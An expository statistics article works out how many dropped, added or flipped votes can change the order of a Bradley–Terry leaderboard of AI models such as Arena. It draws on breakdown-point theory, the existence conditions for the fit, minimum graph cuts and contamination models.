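# How many corrupted votes can reorder a Bradley–Terry leaderboard of AI models

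## How public AI leaderboards turn votes into a ranking

A public AI leaderboard ranks AI models by how people judge their answers. The best known is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read two answers from models whose names are hidden, and choose between them. Arena fits a statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, to these choices to give each AI model a score, then ranks the AI models by score.

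Anyone can vote, and some people vote carelessly or dishonestly. In robust statistics, the study of how estimates behave when part of the data is wrong, the breakdown point is roughly the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate meaningless. Readers of a leaderboard, however, mostly want to know which model is first and which are near the top. The top models' scores are close together, so far fewer bad votes than it would take to make the scores meaningless might still change the order. The number needed depends on the details of how the scores are fitted.

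### From a prompt to a recorded vote

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how the platform collects votes. A visitor writes a prompt, and the platform picks two models to answer it, choosing some models more often than others. It shows the answers side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count, and neither do votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves. A prompt without a vote does not affect the ranking.

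Since May 2026, the leaderboard has also counted votes from a second source. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two randomly sampled models. Arena found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so it added a correction for each bias to the fit.

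The first leaderboard, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published in *Chatbot Arena* in May 2023, used Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo updates two ratings after every game by an amount that depends on their current values, so the order of the games matters. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which processing the same games in reverse changed the ratings substantially. This is tolerable in chess, where players' skill changes, but as Clayton points out in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, a language model stays more or less the same once its training ends. It therefore makes more sense to fit all the votes at once, and Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which does this.

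The project began inside the research organisation LMSYS and later became a company. Its public log held 1,799,991 comparisons by mid-August 2024. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on its text leaderboard. Since August 2025, the vote total has included comparisons with models that Arena has removed, so not all of the votes bear directly on the models listed.

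Developers use the results to evaluate and design models, and buyers use public leaderboards to choose them. Labs also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, appeared as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Arena makes money by selling evaluations to labs and other firms.

### The Bradley–Terry fit

The model dates from the 1950s and builds on work by Zermelo in the 1920s. It gives each competitor i a single number, the score θᵢ, and sets the chance that i beats j to

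P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the gap θᵢ − θⱼ is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. The two models have an even chance of winning when the gap is zero, and the stronger model has a 73% chance when it is one logit.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. The votes therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, which has to be set by convention. Arena sets it by fixing one older model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

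The fit is by maximum likelihood: it takes the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. Write y = 1 for a vote that i wins, y = 0 for one that j wins and y = ½ for a tie. The fitted scores maximise the sum, over all votes, of

y · log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − y) · log σ(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary logistic regression in which each vote is a row with +1 in the column for one model and −1 in the column for the other. Setting the derivative with respect to θᵢ to zero shows that the fitted scores must predict as many wins for model i, against the opponents it met, as it actually had, counting ties as half wins. A model that has never lost or tied therefore has no finite score, because no finite score predicts a perfect record. This condition must hold for all models at once, so a vote between B and C can move A relative to both.

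Arena's older code doubles the weights in the tie rule, giving a win a weight of 2 and a tie a weight of 1 in each direction. The doubling doesn't change the best-fitting scores, and it let Arena use standard software that accepts only wins and losses. However, treating the doubled rows as separate votes when computing uncertainty makes the intervals too narrow by a factor of √2. Huang and colleagues also mention discarding ties as an alternative. Arena's changelog, which runs from July 2025 to late October 2026, contains no change to the treatment of ties.

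The same code counts "both are bad" votes as ties. Chen and colleagues found that these made up 20.6% of all votes in August 2024. They also found that, for pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while the share of decisive votes fell. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Under the half-win rule, this drift should shrink the fitted gap between two unchanged models even if voters haven't changed their minds about which is better.

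### Three models, thirty votes

Suppose three models have met in pairs, ten votes to a pair.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A against C | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B against C | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Counting each tie as half a win, A has 12 wins, B has 11.5 and C has 6.5. Fixing C's score at zero and solving the conditions gives A a score of 0.766 and B a score of 0.696. With these scores, A beats B with probability 0.517 and C with probability 0.683. Over ten votes against each, A's expected wins are therefore 12.0, matching its actual total.

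The fitted chances differ from the results in the table. A took 65% of the points against C, but its fitted chance is 68%, while B took 70% and its fitted chance is 67%. They differ because each model gets a single score for all its opponents, so the fit balances A's narrow head-to-head edge over B against B's better record against C. A ends up 0.07 logits ahead of B.

### From logits to points

Arena publishes numbers in the range of chess ratings rather than logits, and descriptions of the conversion disagree. Huang and colleagues write it as 400 times the fitted score plus constants, and Arena has described "multiplying them by 400 and adding 1000". If that score is the θ in the formula above, one logit equals 400 points.

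The code settles it. In the notebook that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reproduces, the entries of the regression are not +1 and −1 but +ln 10 and −ln 10. The fitted coefficient is therefore θ / ln 10, and multiplying by 400 gives

points = (400 / ln 10) · θ + constant ≈ 174 · θ + constant.

On this scale a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, as in chess.

Because that notebook is the older code, the scale should be checked against published intervals. If a model has n votes against opponents of about its own strength, each vote is close to a coin toss, and the standard error of its score is about 2/√n logits. At 174 points per logit, the 95% interval is about ±681/√n points. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) lists a Claude Opus 4.1 model at 1,484 ± 7 on 9,408 votes. The formula gives ±7.0, while 400 points per logit would give ±16. The approximation is rough, since ties make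 the outcomes less scattered than coin tosses and other features of the fit widen the intervals, but these effects are too small to explain a factor of 2.3. Taking the 400 literally would therefore misjudge the effect of a vote by that factor.

In the example, A leads B by 12 points. With only thirty votes, the 95% interval on that lead is roughly ±180 points.

### Intervals, ranks and the present top ten

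Until July 2025, Arena computed its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new set of votes at random, with replacement, from the recorded votes, refit the scores, and repeated this about a hundred times to measure how much the scores varied. It now uses a closed-form formula from large-sample theory, which gave nearly identical intervals in Arena's comparison. At the same time, Arena began giving less weight to votes on frequent pairings to offset uneven sampling, and this reweighting widened the intervals.

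LMArena has also changed the rank it publishes. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above this model's lower end. In the example from LMArena's announcement, model C is third by score. Only A is clearly above it, but A, B, D and E all might be, so its spread is 2 to 5. LMArena treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap. It previously showed only the best rank, which ranked new models with few votes and wide intervals too favorably.

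In November 2026 the top ten scores were 1,527, 1,520, 1,512, 1,512, 1,507, 1,504, 1,503, 1,502, 1,502 and 1,501. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 7-point lead means it would win 51% of decisive comparisons with the runner-up. Its 26-point lead over the tenth-placed model means it would win only 53.7% of decisive comparisons with that model.

The most recent figures for interval widths at the top come from a third-party copy of Arena's table, CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026). For March, it gives ±3 points for gemini-2.5-pro on about 103,000 votes and ±9 for gpt-5.4-high on 4,965. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model. At that count, the rough formula gives ±22, nearly the whole distance from first place to tenth. The intervals of two models 7 points apart stop overlapping only when their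 half-widths add up to less than 7, which takes tens of thousands of votes for each model. The overlap rule is cautious. If two independent scores each have a margin of ±5, the gap between them has a margin of about ±7, so an 8-point lead would be statistically significant even though Arena's intervals would still overlap.

Arena can also adjust for style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms to the regression for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The length difference is measured relative to the combined length, so a 20-word gap counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The coefficients on these terms capture voters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers, and the model scores reflect what remains. Length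 had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, the same votes placed GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up substantially. Arena still uses style control, though in August 2025 it made the plain Bradley–Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard, where style seemed to work differently.

### Dropping, adding and flipping votes

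An interval describes how much the scores would vary if similar people voted again, independently and in good faith. It doesn't account for someone who chooses which votes to change. Measuring the effect of such tampering requires specifying the type of change, and there are three basic types.

Dropping a vote means deleting it from the record. Huang and colleagues do this to test whether a ranking depends on a handful of votes that might easily not have been cast, so the test doesn't assume that anyone cheated. Adding a vote means inserting a new one, which is what a dishonest visitor to the live site can actually do. Flipping a vote means reversing its outcome, as if an otherwise honest voter had pressed the wrong button or taken a bribe.

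In the three-model example, dropping, adding or flipping a single vote is enough to put B first instead of A. Dropping one of A's wins over B levels their direct record at 4.5 points each, and B's better results against C then put it ahead by 13 rating points. Adding a win for B over A puts B ahead by 11, and flipping one of A's wins over B puts B ahead by 36. The flip moves the gap about twice as far as either of the other changes because it both removes a win for A and adds one for B. The budget for a change in the ranking is the smallest number of corrupted votes that produces it. Here the budget for changing first place is one vote, whichever kind of corruption is allowed.

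The budget depends just as much on which change to the ranking is intended. The most obvious is a change in first place. Another is a change in the top-k set, which is the k highest-ranked models regardless of order. The top five, for example, changes only when a model crosses the line between fifth and sixth, not when first and second swap. For the whole order, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of models that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1.

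Swapping A and B in a ranking of three models lowers Kendall's tau to 1/3. Arena's text leaderboard has 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs, so swapping the first and second lowers tau only to 0.99998.

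## What a breakdown point measures for scores and for ranks

In the three-model example, one corrupted vote changes which model ranks first. The breakdown point measures a more drastic failure. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave it a simple form for finite samples in 1983. It applies to Bradley–Terry scores, though its value depends heavily on what the adversary may do, but ranks need a different definition.

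### The mean and the median

Suppose someone may replace k of the n observations in a sample with any values they like. The breakdown point is the share k/n at which they first become able to push the estimate past every bound. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, write it as

(1/n) · min { k : sup D(T(x), T(x′)) = ∞ },

where T(x) is the estimate from the original sample x, D is a distance between estimates, and the supremum runs over all samples x′ that differ from x in at most k observations.

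The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single value, if large enough, can move it any distance. Moving the median any distance takes at least ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ bad values out of n. With five observations, two bad values leave the median within the range of the three good ones, but a third can move it any distance. No estimate of location that shifts by the same amount as the data has a higher breakdown point than the median.

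Adding observations gives a slightly different count. If m added observations are enough to break the estimate, their share is m/(n + m), which is 1/(n + 1) for the mean and exactly one half for the median. In large samples the two conventions barely differ for these estimates, but they differ greatly for votes. Deleting observations cannot break a mean or a median, because the remaining data stay within the original range, but it can break Bradley–Terry scores.

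An estimate of spread can also break down by falling to zero. The median absolute deviation measures spread by the median distance from the median. Davies and Gather apply it to eleven numbers, five of which equal 1.3, and get a spread of 0.2. Changing one more number to 1.3 makes the spread zero, although five still differ from 1.3. They count this as breakdown, so the breakdown point for this sample is 1/11. If all eleven numbers had been different, breakdown would have taken five changes. The breakdown point therefore depends on the sample as well as the method.

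### Added data in logistic regression

A logistic regression predicts an outcome of 0 or 1 from a set of explanatory variables, or covariates. It multiplies each covariate by a coefficient and turns the sum into the probability that the outcome is 1. For votes, the covariates are the +1 and −1 that mark the two competing AI models, and the coefficients are the models' scores. The fit can fail because the coefficients go to infinity, so that the regression predicts some outcomes with certainty, or because they shrink to zero, so that the covariates have no effect on the prediction.

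*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that if the original data have a finite fit, adding observations cannot make the coefficients infinite. Earlier work had asserted that extreme outliers could. The proof compares losses, where an observation's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its outcome. If every coefficient is zero, each outcome has probability one half, so n original and m added observations have a total loss of (n + m) ln 2. As the coefficients grow in any direction, the probability of at least one original outcome approaches zero, so its loss rises without limit. Past some size of the coefficients, that loss alone exceeds (n + m) ln 2, so the best-fitting coefficients must be smaller than that.

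If two models have met only each other, and one has w wins and l losses, the fitted gap between their scores is ln(w/l), which grows slowly as false wins are added. Multiplying the wins by 1,000 takes 999 false wins for every real one and adds 6.9 logits, or 1,200 Arena points, which is a huge but finite distortion.

Shrinking the coefficients to zero takes far fewer outliers. Croux and colleagues showed that it is always enough to add two observations per covariate, with the same extreme value of that covariate and opposite outcomes. Any appreciable coefficient would make the model nearly certain of one outcome at that extreme value, and the observation with the other outcome would then have a larger loss than the entire dataset has with zero coefficients. The model could avoid this by placing its 50% line through the pair, but then it would get original observations badly wrong. The number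 of outliers needed doesn't grow with the sample, so the breakdown point tends to zero as the data accumulate. In a classic set of 39 observations on the constriction of blood vessels, one outlier was enough to drive coefficients of 5.2 and 4.6 towards zero and bring the share of correct classifications close to 50%. Croux and colleagues also point out that this failure is hard to notice, because the standard errors explode when the coefficients explode but not when they shrink to zero.

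The theorem's proof does not carry over to Arena's votes, because it requires covariates that an adversary can make arbitrarily large, and every vote is coded with the same +1 and −1. Arena's style control adds other columns, but its measure of relative length is also bounded. If the theorem did apply, the 427 models would have 426 free scores, and the number of outliers would be 852 however many millions of votes Arena had collected.

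To make all the scores equal, an adversary has to cancel each model's surplus, which is its wins minus its losses. This is because the fitted scores must predict each model's actual number of wins, and equal scores predict that every model wins exactly half its games. An added vote lowers one model's surplus by one and raises another's by one, so the smallest number of added votes is the sum of the positive surpluses. In the three-model example, the surpluses are +4 for A, +3 for B and −7 for C, so seven added wins for C, four over A and three over B, make the scores equal. Those seven votes are 19% of the enlarged data set. A model that won 60% of 10,000 decisive votes has a surplus of 2,000, and cancelling it takes at least 2,000 added losses. Because the surpluses grow in proportion to the votes, the share of added votes needed doesn't fall to zero as it does with extreme covariates.

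### Replaced data and the limit on every estimator

Replacement is more dangerous than addition because it also removes observations that keep the fit finite. A logistic fit exists only if no linear rule in the covariates separates the 1s from the 0s, including rules that leave some of both on the boundary. Christmann and Rousseeuw (1999), in *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, define the overlap of a data set as the smallest number of observations whose removal leaves the data separated, and so without a finite fit. They computed it for several standard data sets and often found it small. The overlap was five in a set of 189 births with ten explanatory variables, six in a food-stamp study of 150 households, and 213 in a laboratory study of blood-clot filters with 3,200 observations.

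The overlap is also the number of replacements that sends the fit to infinity, and Croux and colleagues report that this number is the same for every sensible estimator. This result comes from a theorem in Christmann (1994), *Least median of weighted squares in logistic regression with large strata*, which shows that no estimator meeting a weak condition has a high breakdown point for binary data. Christmann and Rousseeuw explain that even when the logistic model is exactly right, every outcome may be the same by chance, and then nothing in the sample keeps the coefficients finite. Since samples with little or no overlap can always occur, no method has a high breakdown point on every sample.

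The condition matters because some ordinary methods necessarily violate it. Suppose the fit includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared scores. Setting all the scores to zero gives a loss of n ln 2, so the best fit cannot have a sum of squares above n ln 2 / λ, whatever the votes are. A penalised fit therefore never diverges. That does not make it immune to corruption, because false votes still move the scores within the bound.

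Grouped data are a more substantial exception. If many observations share the same covariates, the analyst can treat each group, or stratum, as one observation with a success rate. Christmann showed that a modified estimator of the least-median type then has a breakdown point of about one half. Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, explains why standard robust methods can fail without groups. These methods discard the observations that fit worst, which in binary data are the ones that prevent separation, so discarding them can make the fit break down.

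Votes on a leaderboard come in groups, since all the votes between the same two models have the same row. Whether a robust method can withstand the corruption of nearly half of the pairs depends on how the pairs connect the models.

### When Bradley–Terry scores diverge

A model that wins every vote has no finite score. More generally, Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are not all finite exactly when the models can be divided into two groups such that one group won every vote between them.

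*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) illustrates this with four teams. Teams a and b play each other twice and win one game each, as do c and d. In the only other game, a beats c. Every team has at least one win and one loss, and only a has more wins than losses, yet the fit puts a and b infinitely far above c and d. Because neither c nor d ever beats a or b, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two groups widens. A single win for c or d over a or b would make every score finite.

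Their test for this draws an arrow from the winner of each game to the loser. If arrows lead from every team to every other, directly or through other teams, all the scores are finite. If a path leads from i to j but none leads back, the fitted chance that i beats j is 1. If no path runs in either direction, any probability fits the data equally well. A standard algorithm finds all the paths in time proportional to the cube of the number of teams. A tie that counts as half a win for each side, as it does on Arena, adds an arrow in each direction. Statistical models that give ties their own probability need a more elaborate version of the test.

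*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) also gives a way to check, before any voting, whether the scores are likely to be finite. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the planned votes would provide about each gap between scores. The matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue is low when some group of models has few informative votes connecting it to the rest. If that eigenvalue, totalled over all votes, is at least 2 ln M for M models, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√M. For 427 models, the threshold is 12.1 and the probability is at most 10%. A vote between equal models contributes a quarter of a unit, so the threshold requires at least about 50 votes for every model. Arena's minimum of 1,000 is well above what the threshold requires, provided that no group of models is nearly cut off from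 the others.

### How many deletions make the scores diverge

Ford's condition also gives how many votes must be dropped to make a finite fit diverge. The derivation below starts from that condition and is not a theorem of Butler and Whelan.

For any group S that leaves out at least one model, L(S) is the number of votes in which a model outside S beat or tied with a model inside S. Deleting all of these votes leaves S with no losses or ties against the other models, so the condition fails. The score gap between S and the other models then becomes infinite, or undetermined if no votes between them remain. If at least one of the votes counted in L(S) survives for every S, the condition holds and the scores stay finite. So the smallest number of deletions that makes the condition fail is the minimum of L(S) over all such groups.

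Making scores diverge therefore means splitting the models into two groups and removing every vote that one group won against the other, along with every tie between them. When one group is a single model, this means deleting all its losses and ties, which sends it to the top, or all its wins and ties, which sends it to the bottom. The smallest number of removals over all splits is the overlap of Christmann and Rousseeuw, specialised to votes, and network-flow algorithms can find it without trying every split. If there are no ties, flipping those votes has the same effect as deleting them, and fewer flips would not be enough, because every vote that one group won against the other has to go.

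To see what the breakdown point measures, suppose models A, B and C have often been compared with one another, while D is new and has been compared only with C.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 65 | 35 |
| B against C | 55 | 45 |
| C against D | 7 | 3 |

With C's score fixed at zero, the fit puts A at 107 points, B at 36 and D at −147. D won three of the 310 votes in the dataset. Deleting those three votes, about 1% of the data, sends D's score to minus infinity, and deleting fewer votes can't make any score diverge. The ranking doesn't change, because D was already last. The gaps between the other three models don't change either, because D was compared only with C.

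Changing first place takes more deletions than making a score diverge, but it can be done through the same small set of votes between C and D. Deleting six of C's seven wins over D leaves D with three wins and one loss against C, which puts D 191 points above C and ahead of A. It would take 31 deletions for B to overtake A. In the earlier example with thirty votes, deleting one vote changes the leader, while making a score diverge takes seven deletions (C's six wins and its tie). So the number of deletions that breaks the scores is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number that changes first place.

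### The smallest cut of the comparison graph

The derivation above concerns the maximum-likelihood fit. A more robust way of computing scores might tolerate more corrupted votes, but there is a known limit on how much corruption any reasonable method can tolerate in regressions where the covariates are fixed and only the responses can be corrupted. That limit carries over to the comparison graph.

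Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, state the limit for linear models with N observations. Choose a non-zero set of coefficients and count the observations for which it predicts exactly zero. Let h be the largest count that any choice can reach. Then the breakdown point is at most

(1/N) · ⌊(N − h + 1)/2⌋.

It holds for every estimator with the property that adding a linear function of the covariates to all the responses shifts the estimated coefficients by the same function. Müller proves a general version in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*. The h observations carry no information about the chosen direction, so the estimate in that direction depends on the other N − h. If an adversary shifts the responses of half of those by a large amount, the resulting sample could equally well have come from shifting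 the other half the opposite way. The two possible original samples have very different coefficients, and no estimator can stay close to both.

For comparisons between models, h has a direct meaning. This too is a derivation. The row for a comparison of i with j predicts βᵢ − βⱼ, which is zero when the two coefficients are equal. With one model's score fixed, so that raising all the scores together doesn't count, a non-zero choice of coefficients has to divide the models into at least two groups with different values. It predicts zero for comparisons within a group and something else for comparisons between groups. To make h as large as possible, one therefore looks for the split into two groups with the fewest comparisons across it. Graph theorists call this number the smallest cut. If it equals c, then N − h = c, and the breakdown point is at most

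(1/N) · ⌊(c + 1)/2⌋.

The smallest cut is at most the number of votes on the least-compared model, because separating that model from the others is one possible split. In the four-model example, c is 10 and the ceiling is 5 corrupted comparisons out of 310. On Arena, if one listed model has 1,000 votes, the ceiling is 500 out of 9,241,799, or 0.005%. Millions more votes on other models would lower this percentage without making any score less reliable. The percentage describes the most weakly connected model on the board, which is probably not the one readers care about.

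The theorem of Mizera and Müller applies to responses that can take any real value, as if voters reported how many points better one answer was. A single such response breaks a least-squares fit, whereas methods that penalise large errors very gently, such as one based on the Cauchy distribution, reach the ceiling exactly. Votes cannot take extreme values, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. But when there are no ties, the number of deletions needed to make the scores diverge has the same ceiling, because one side won at most half of the c votes across the smallest cut, and deleting that side's wins is enough. With many ties the number can be higher, because the adversary must delete the ties too.

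The same limit applies to the grouped methods. Neykov and Müller, in *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models*, study estimators that fit the model to the best-fitting part of the data and ignore the rest. They show that h determines the highest breakdown point these estimators can reach in grouped logistic regression. One example has nine groups of vaccinated people and h equal to 6, so the highest possible breakdown point is 2/9. When they replaced one group's result with a false record of no successes in 1,000 attempts, the trimmed estimate moved by an average of 0.07 per coefficient, and the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate by 1.11. With a second false record, the trimmed estimate moved by 0.67 and was diverging to infinity.

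They note that h is small when the covariates are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, and much larger in designed experiments. Comparison data have many alignments, because a pair that leaves out a given model carries no information about that model's score. If all 427 models on Arena had met one another, and each pair's whole record counted as one observation, there would be 90,951 observations. Isolating one model would remove 426 of them, so corrupting 213, or 0.23% of the total, would be enough to break any estimator the bound covers. A design like this cannot reach the breakdown point of one half that Christmann found for large strata.

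### Why ranks need another definition

Under both Davies and Gather's definition and Müller's, a ranking never breaks down, even if one vote is enough to change the leader. Davies and Gather's definition requires estimates that can lie arbitrarily far apart. Scores meet this requirement because they can go to infinity, but any two rankings of the same models differ by a limited amount. Under Müller's more general definition, an estimate has broken down when no compact region inside the parameter space contains all the values that the adversary can produce. The set of all rankings of a finite list is itself compact, so it always contains those values.

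A ranking can still be meaningful when the scores diverge. Butler and Whelan rank teams with infinite scores by the share of games each would be expected to win if they all met equally often. In their four-team example, the fit has no finite scores for the four teams together, but it still yields a sensible order, with a and b at 0.833 and c and d at 0.167.

Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, replace the single breakdown point with a function. They choose an amount of change δ and ask how much corruption is needed to change the outcome by at least that much:

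ε*(δ) = inf { ε > 0 : sup d(T(p), T(q)) ≥ δ }.

Here p is the distribution of the original data, T(p) is the ranking computed from it, and d is a distance between rankings. The supremum runs over all distributions q within total variation distance ε of p. Replacing k of n observations moves the distribution by k/n in total variation distance, so ε is a share of corrupted data, as before. If the outcome is a real number and δ is infinite, the definition reduces to the ordinary breakdown point.

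They mostly use the share of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders as d. This equals (1 − τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. With three models it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The thirty-vote example is small enough to work out completely if the adversary may only flip votes. Every pair of models has met ten times, and flips don't change that. When every pair has met equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, which start at 12 for A, 11.5 for B and 6.5 for C.

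| Share of pairs reversed | Flips needed | Share of votes | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 3.3% | B, A, C |
| 2/3 | 3 | 10% | B, C, A |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% | C, B, A |

For the second row, the adversary flips three of A's wins over C, which leaves A on 9, behind C on 9.5. A complete reversal requires flipping four of A's wins over C and one of B's. The same leaderboard is therefore very fragile or moderately robust depending on the size of the change in ranking, so no single percentage could describe both.

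Goibert and colleagues studied the Kemeny consensus, not the Bradley–Terry model. In their setting each voter submits a complete ranking, and the Kemeny consensus is the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs on average. Their upper bound on the corruption needed comes from an attack that replaces some of the voters who submitted the consensus ranking with voters who submit its reverse. In one example with four items, corrupting less than 5% of the data was enough to reverse more than half of the pairs.

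The shape of the function depends on how the voters' opinions are distributed. When nearly all voters agree on one ranking, even a small change to the consensus requires altering many votes. When opinions are spread almost evenly over all rankings, altering a few votes can reverse the consensus. The top of a leaderboard is most like a third case, in which nearly all voters are divided between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbours. Altering very few votes can then swap those neighbours, but any larger change still requires altering many. Goibert and colleagues describe the same mechanism in fake reviews, where a seller needs only a few to get ahead of close competitors.

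The definition doesn't depend on Kemeny's method or on Kendall's distance. T can be a Bradley–Terry ranking, and d can be 1 when two rankings have different leaders and 0 when they have the same one. The function then has a single value, the smallest share of votes that an adversary must replace to change first place. Multiplying this share by the number of votes gives a budget in the sense used for the three-model example. If d compares the top ten as a set instead, the same calculation gives the budget for changing which models are in the top ten. Kendall's distance would suit neither purpose, because it gives a swap of the top two models the same weight as a swap of the last two.

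## Guarantees for rankings estimated from corrupted comparisons

The breakdown function of Goibert and colleagues measures how far corrupted data can move a ranking from the one that clean data would have given. Other researchers assume that each model has a true score, that honest votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that an adversary has tampered with some of the data. They then prove how closely an algorithm can recover the true scores, or when it can recover the true top-k set. They define corruption in different ways, and most of their guarantees can be met by an estimate that puts the top models in the wrong order. This helps explain why several of the guarantees hold with almost half the data corrupted, which seems far too generous for a leaderboard whose top two models are 7 points apart.

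Papers in this field usually write scores as positive weights, w = e^θ, so that model i beats model j with probability wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ). With a 7-point lead, the leading model's weight is 4% larger than the other's.

### A fixed share of false votes

Much of this work builds on a contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. Each observation comes from the distribution

(1 − ε) P + ε Q.

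With probability 1 − ε, each comparison is an honest draw from P, the distribution that the true scores imply. Otherwise, it comes from Q, which can be any distribution. The adversary picks Q without seeing the honest draws and cannot delete or alter them.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, worked out how the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee depends on ε. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Part of this error is sampling noise, which shrinks as data accumulate, and the rest is proportional to ε and does not shrink. They note that nobody can estimate ε from the data when Q is unrestricted, so a leaderboard's operator cannot tell from the votes alone how many of them are false.

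This floor is easy to calculate for two models. Suppose A truly leads B by 7 points, the present lead at the top of Arena, and so wins 51.0% of the decisive votes between them. If a share ε of the votes are false votes for B, A's observed share is 0.510 × (1 − ε), which falls to one half when ε is 2.0%. The same even split would arise if B truly led by 7 points and 2.0% of the votes were false votes for A, so no method can tell the two cases apart, however many votes there are.

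With less contamination, the order can be recovered. Chen, Gao and Ren analyse a test that picks the event whose probability differs most between two hypotheses, then checks which hypothesis gives it a probability closer to its observed frequency. Here the event is a win for A, so the test amounts to counting which model won more often. Their error bound applies when ε is less than half the total variation distance between the hypotheses; here, that means below 1.0%. About 22,000 direct votes are enough to keep the two error probabilities below 5% in total if no votes are false, and about 85,000 are enough if 0.5% are false. The average pair on Arena has about 100 votes.

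The Bradley–Terry fit compares two models using their votes against other models as well as their direct votes. But a larger board also helps an adversary, because Q may put every false vote on the same pair. If 0.1% of Arena's votes were false, there would be about 9,200 of them, roughly ninety times the number of votes the average pair has.

### Corrupted pairs

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal et al., 2020) studies a stronger adversary, who sees the true scores and all the honest data before inserting, deleting or changing data. The paper counts corruption by pair. Each compared pair has L votes, summarised as the share that the first model won. A pair is corrupted if this share differs from its honest value, whether the adversary changed one vote or all of them.

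The analysis first lets L go to infinity, so that every clean pair shows its exact win probability. The true scores are then uniquely identifiable if and only if, however the models are split into two groups, clean pairs outnumber corrupted ones among the pairs with one model in each group.

One of their examples shows what goes wrong otherwise. Five models have weights in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21, and seven of the ten possible pairs have been compared. Only three of these pairs match one of the first two models against one of the other three. In each of these three, the adversary multiplies the odds in favour of the first two models by 3.5, which is equivalent to adding 218 points to both models' ratings. The data now fit the weights 14 : 28 : 8 : 8 : 12 perfectly, so the record contains no inconsistency. The weakest model has risen to second and the strongest has dropped to third.

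In general, if at least half of the pairs across some division are corrupted, the adversary can make them all agree with a version of the scores in which one group has moved up, so an observer cannot tell which pairs are clean. If most of the pairs across every division are clean, only the true scores agree with most of the pairs across every division. Any other set of scores overrates one group of models by a larger factor than all the others. Every clean pair between that group and the rest contradicts those scores, so they disagree with most of the pairs across that division.

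If the adversary only changes results, the smallest number of corrupted pairs that violates the condition is half the smallest cut, rounded up. Mizera and Müller's theorem gives the same number as the ceiling for linear models. For 427 AI models that have all been compared with each other, it is again 213 pairs.

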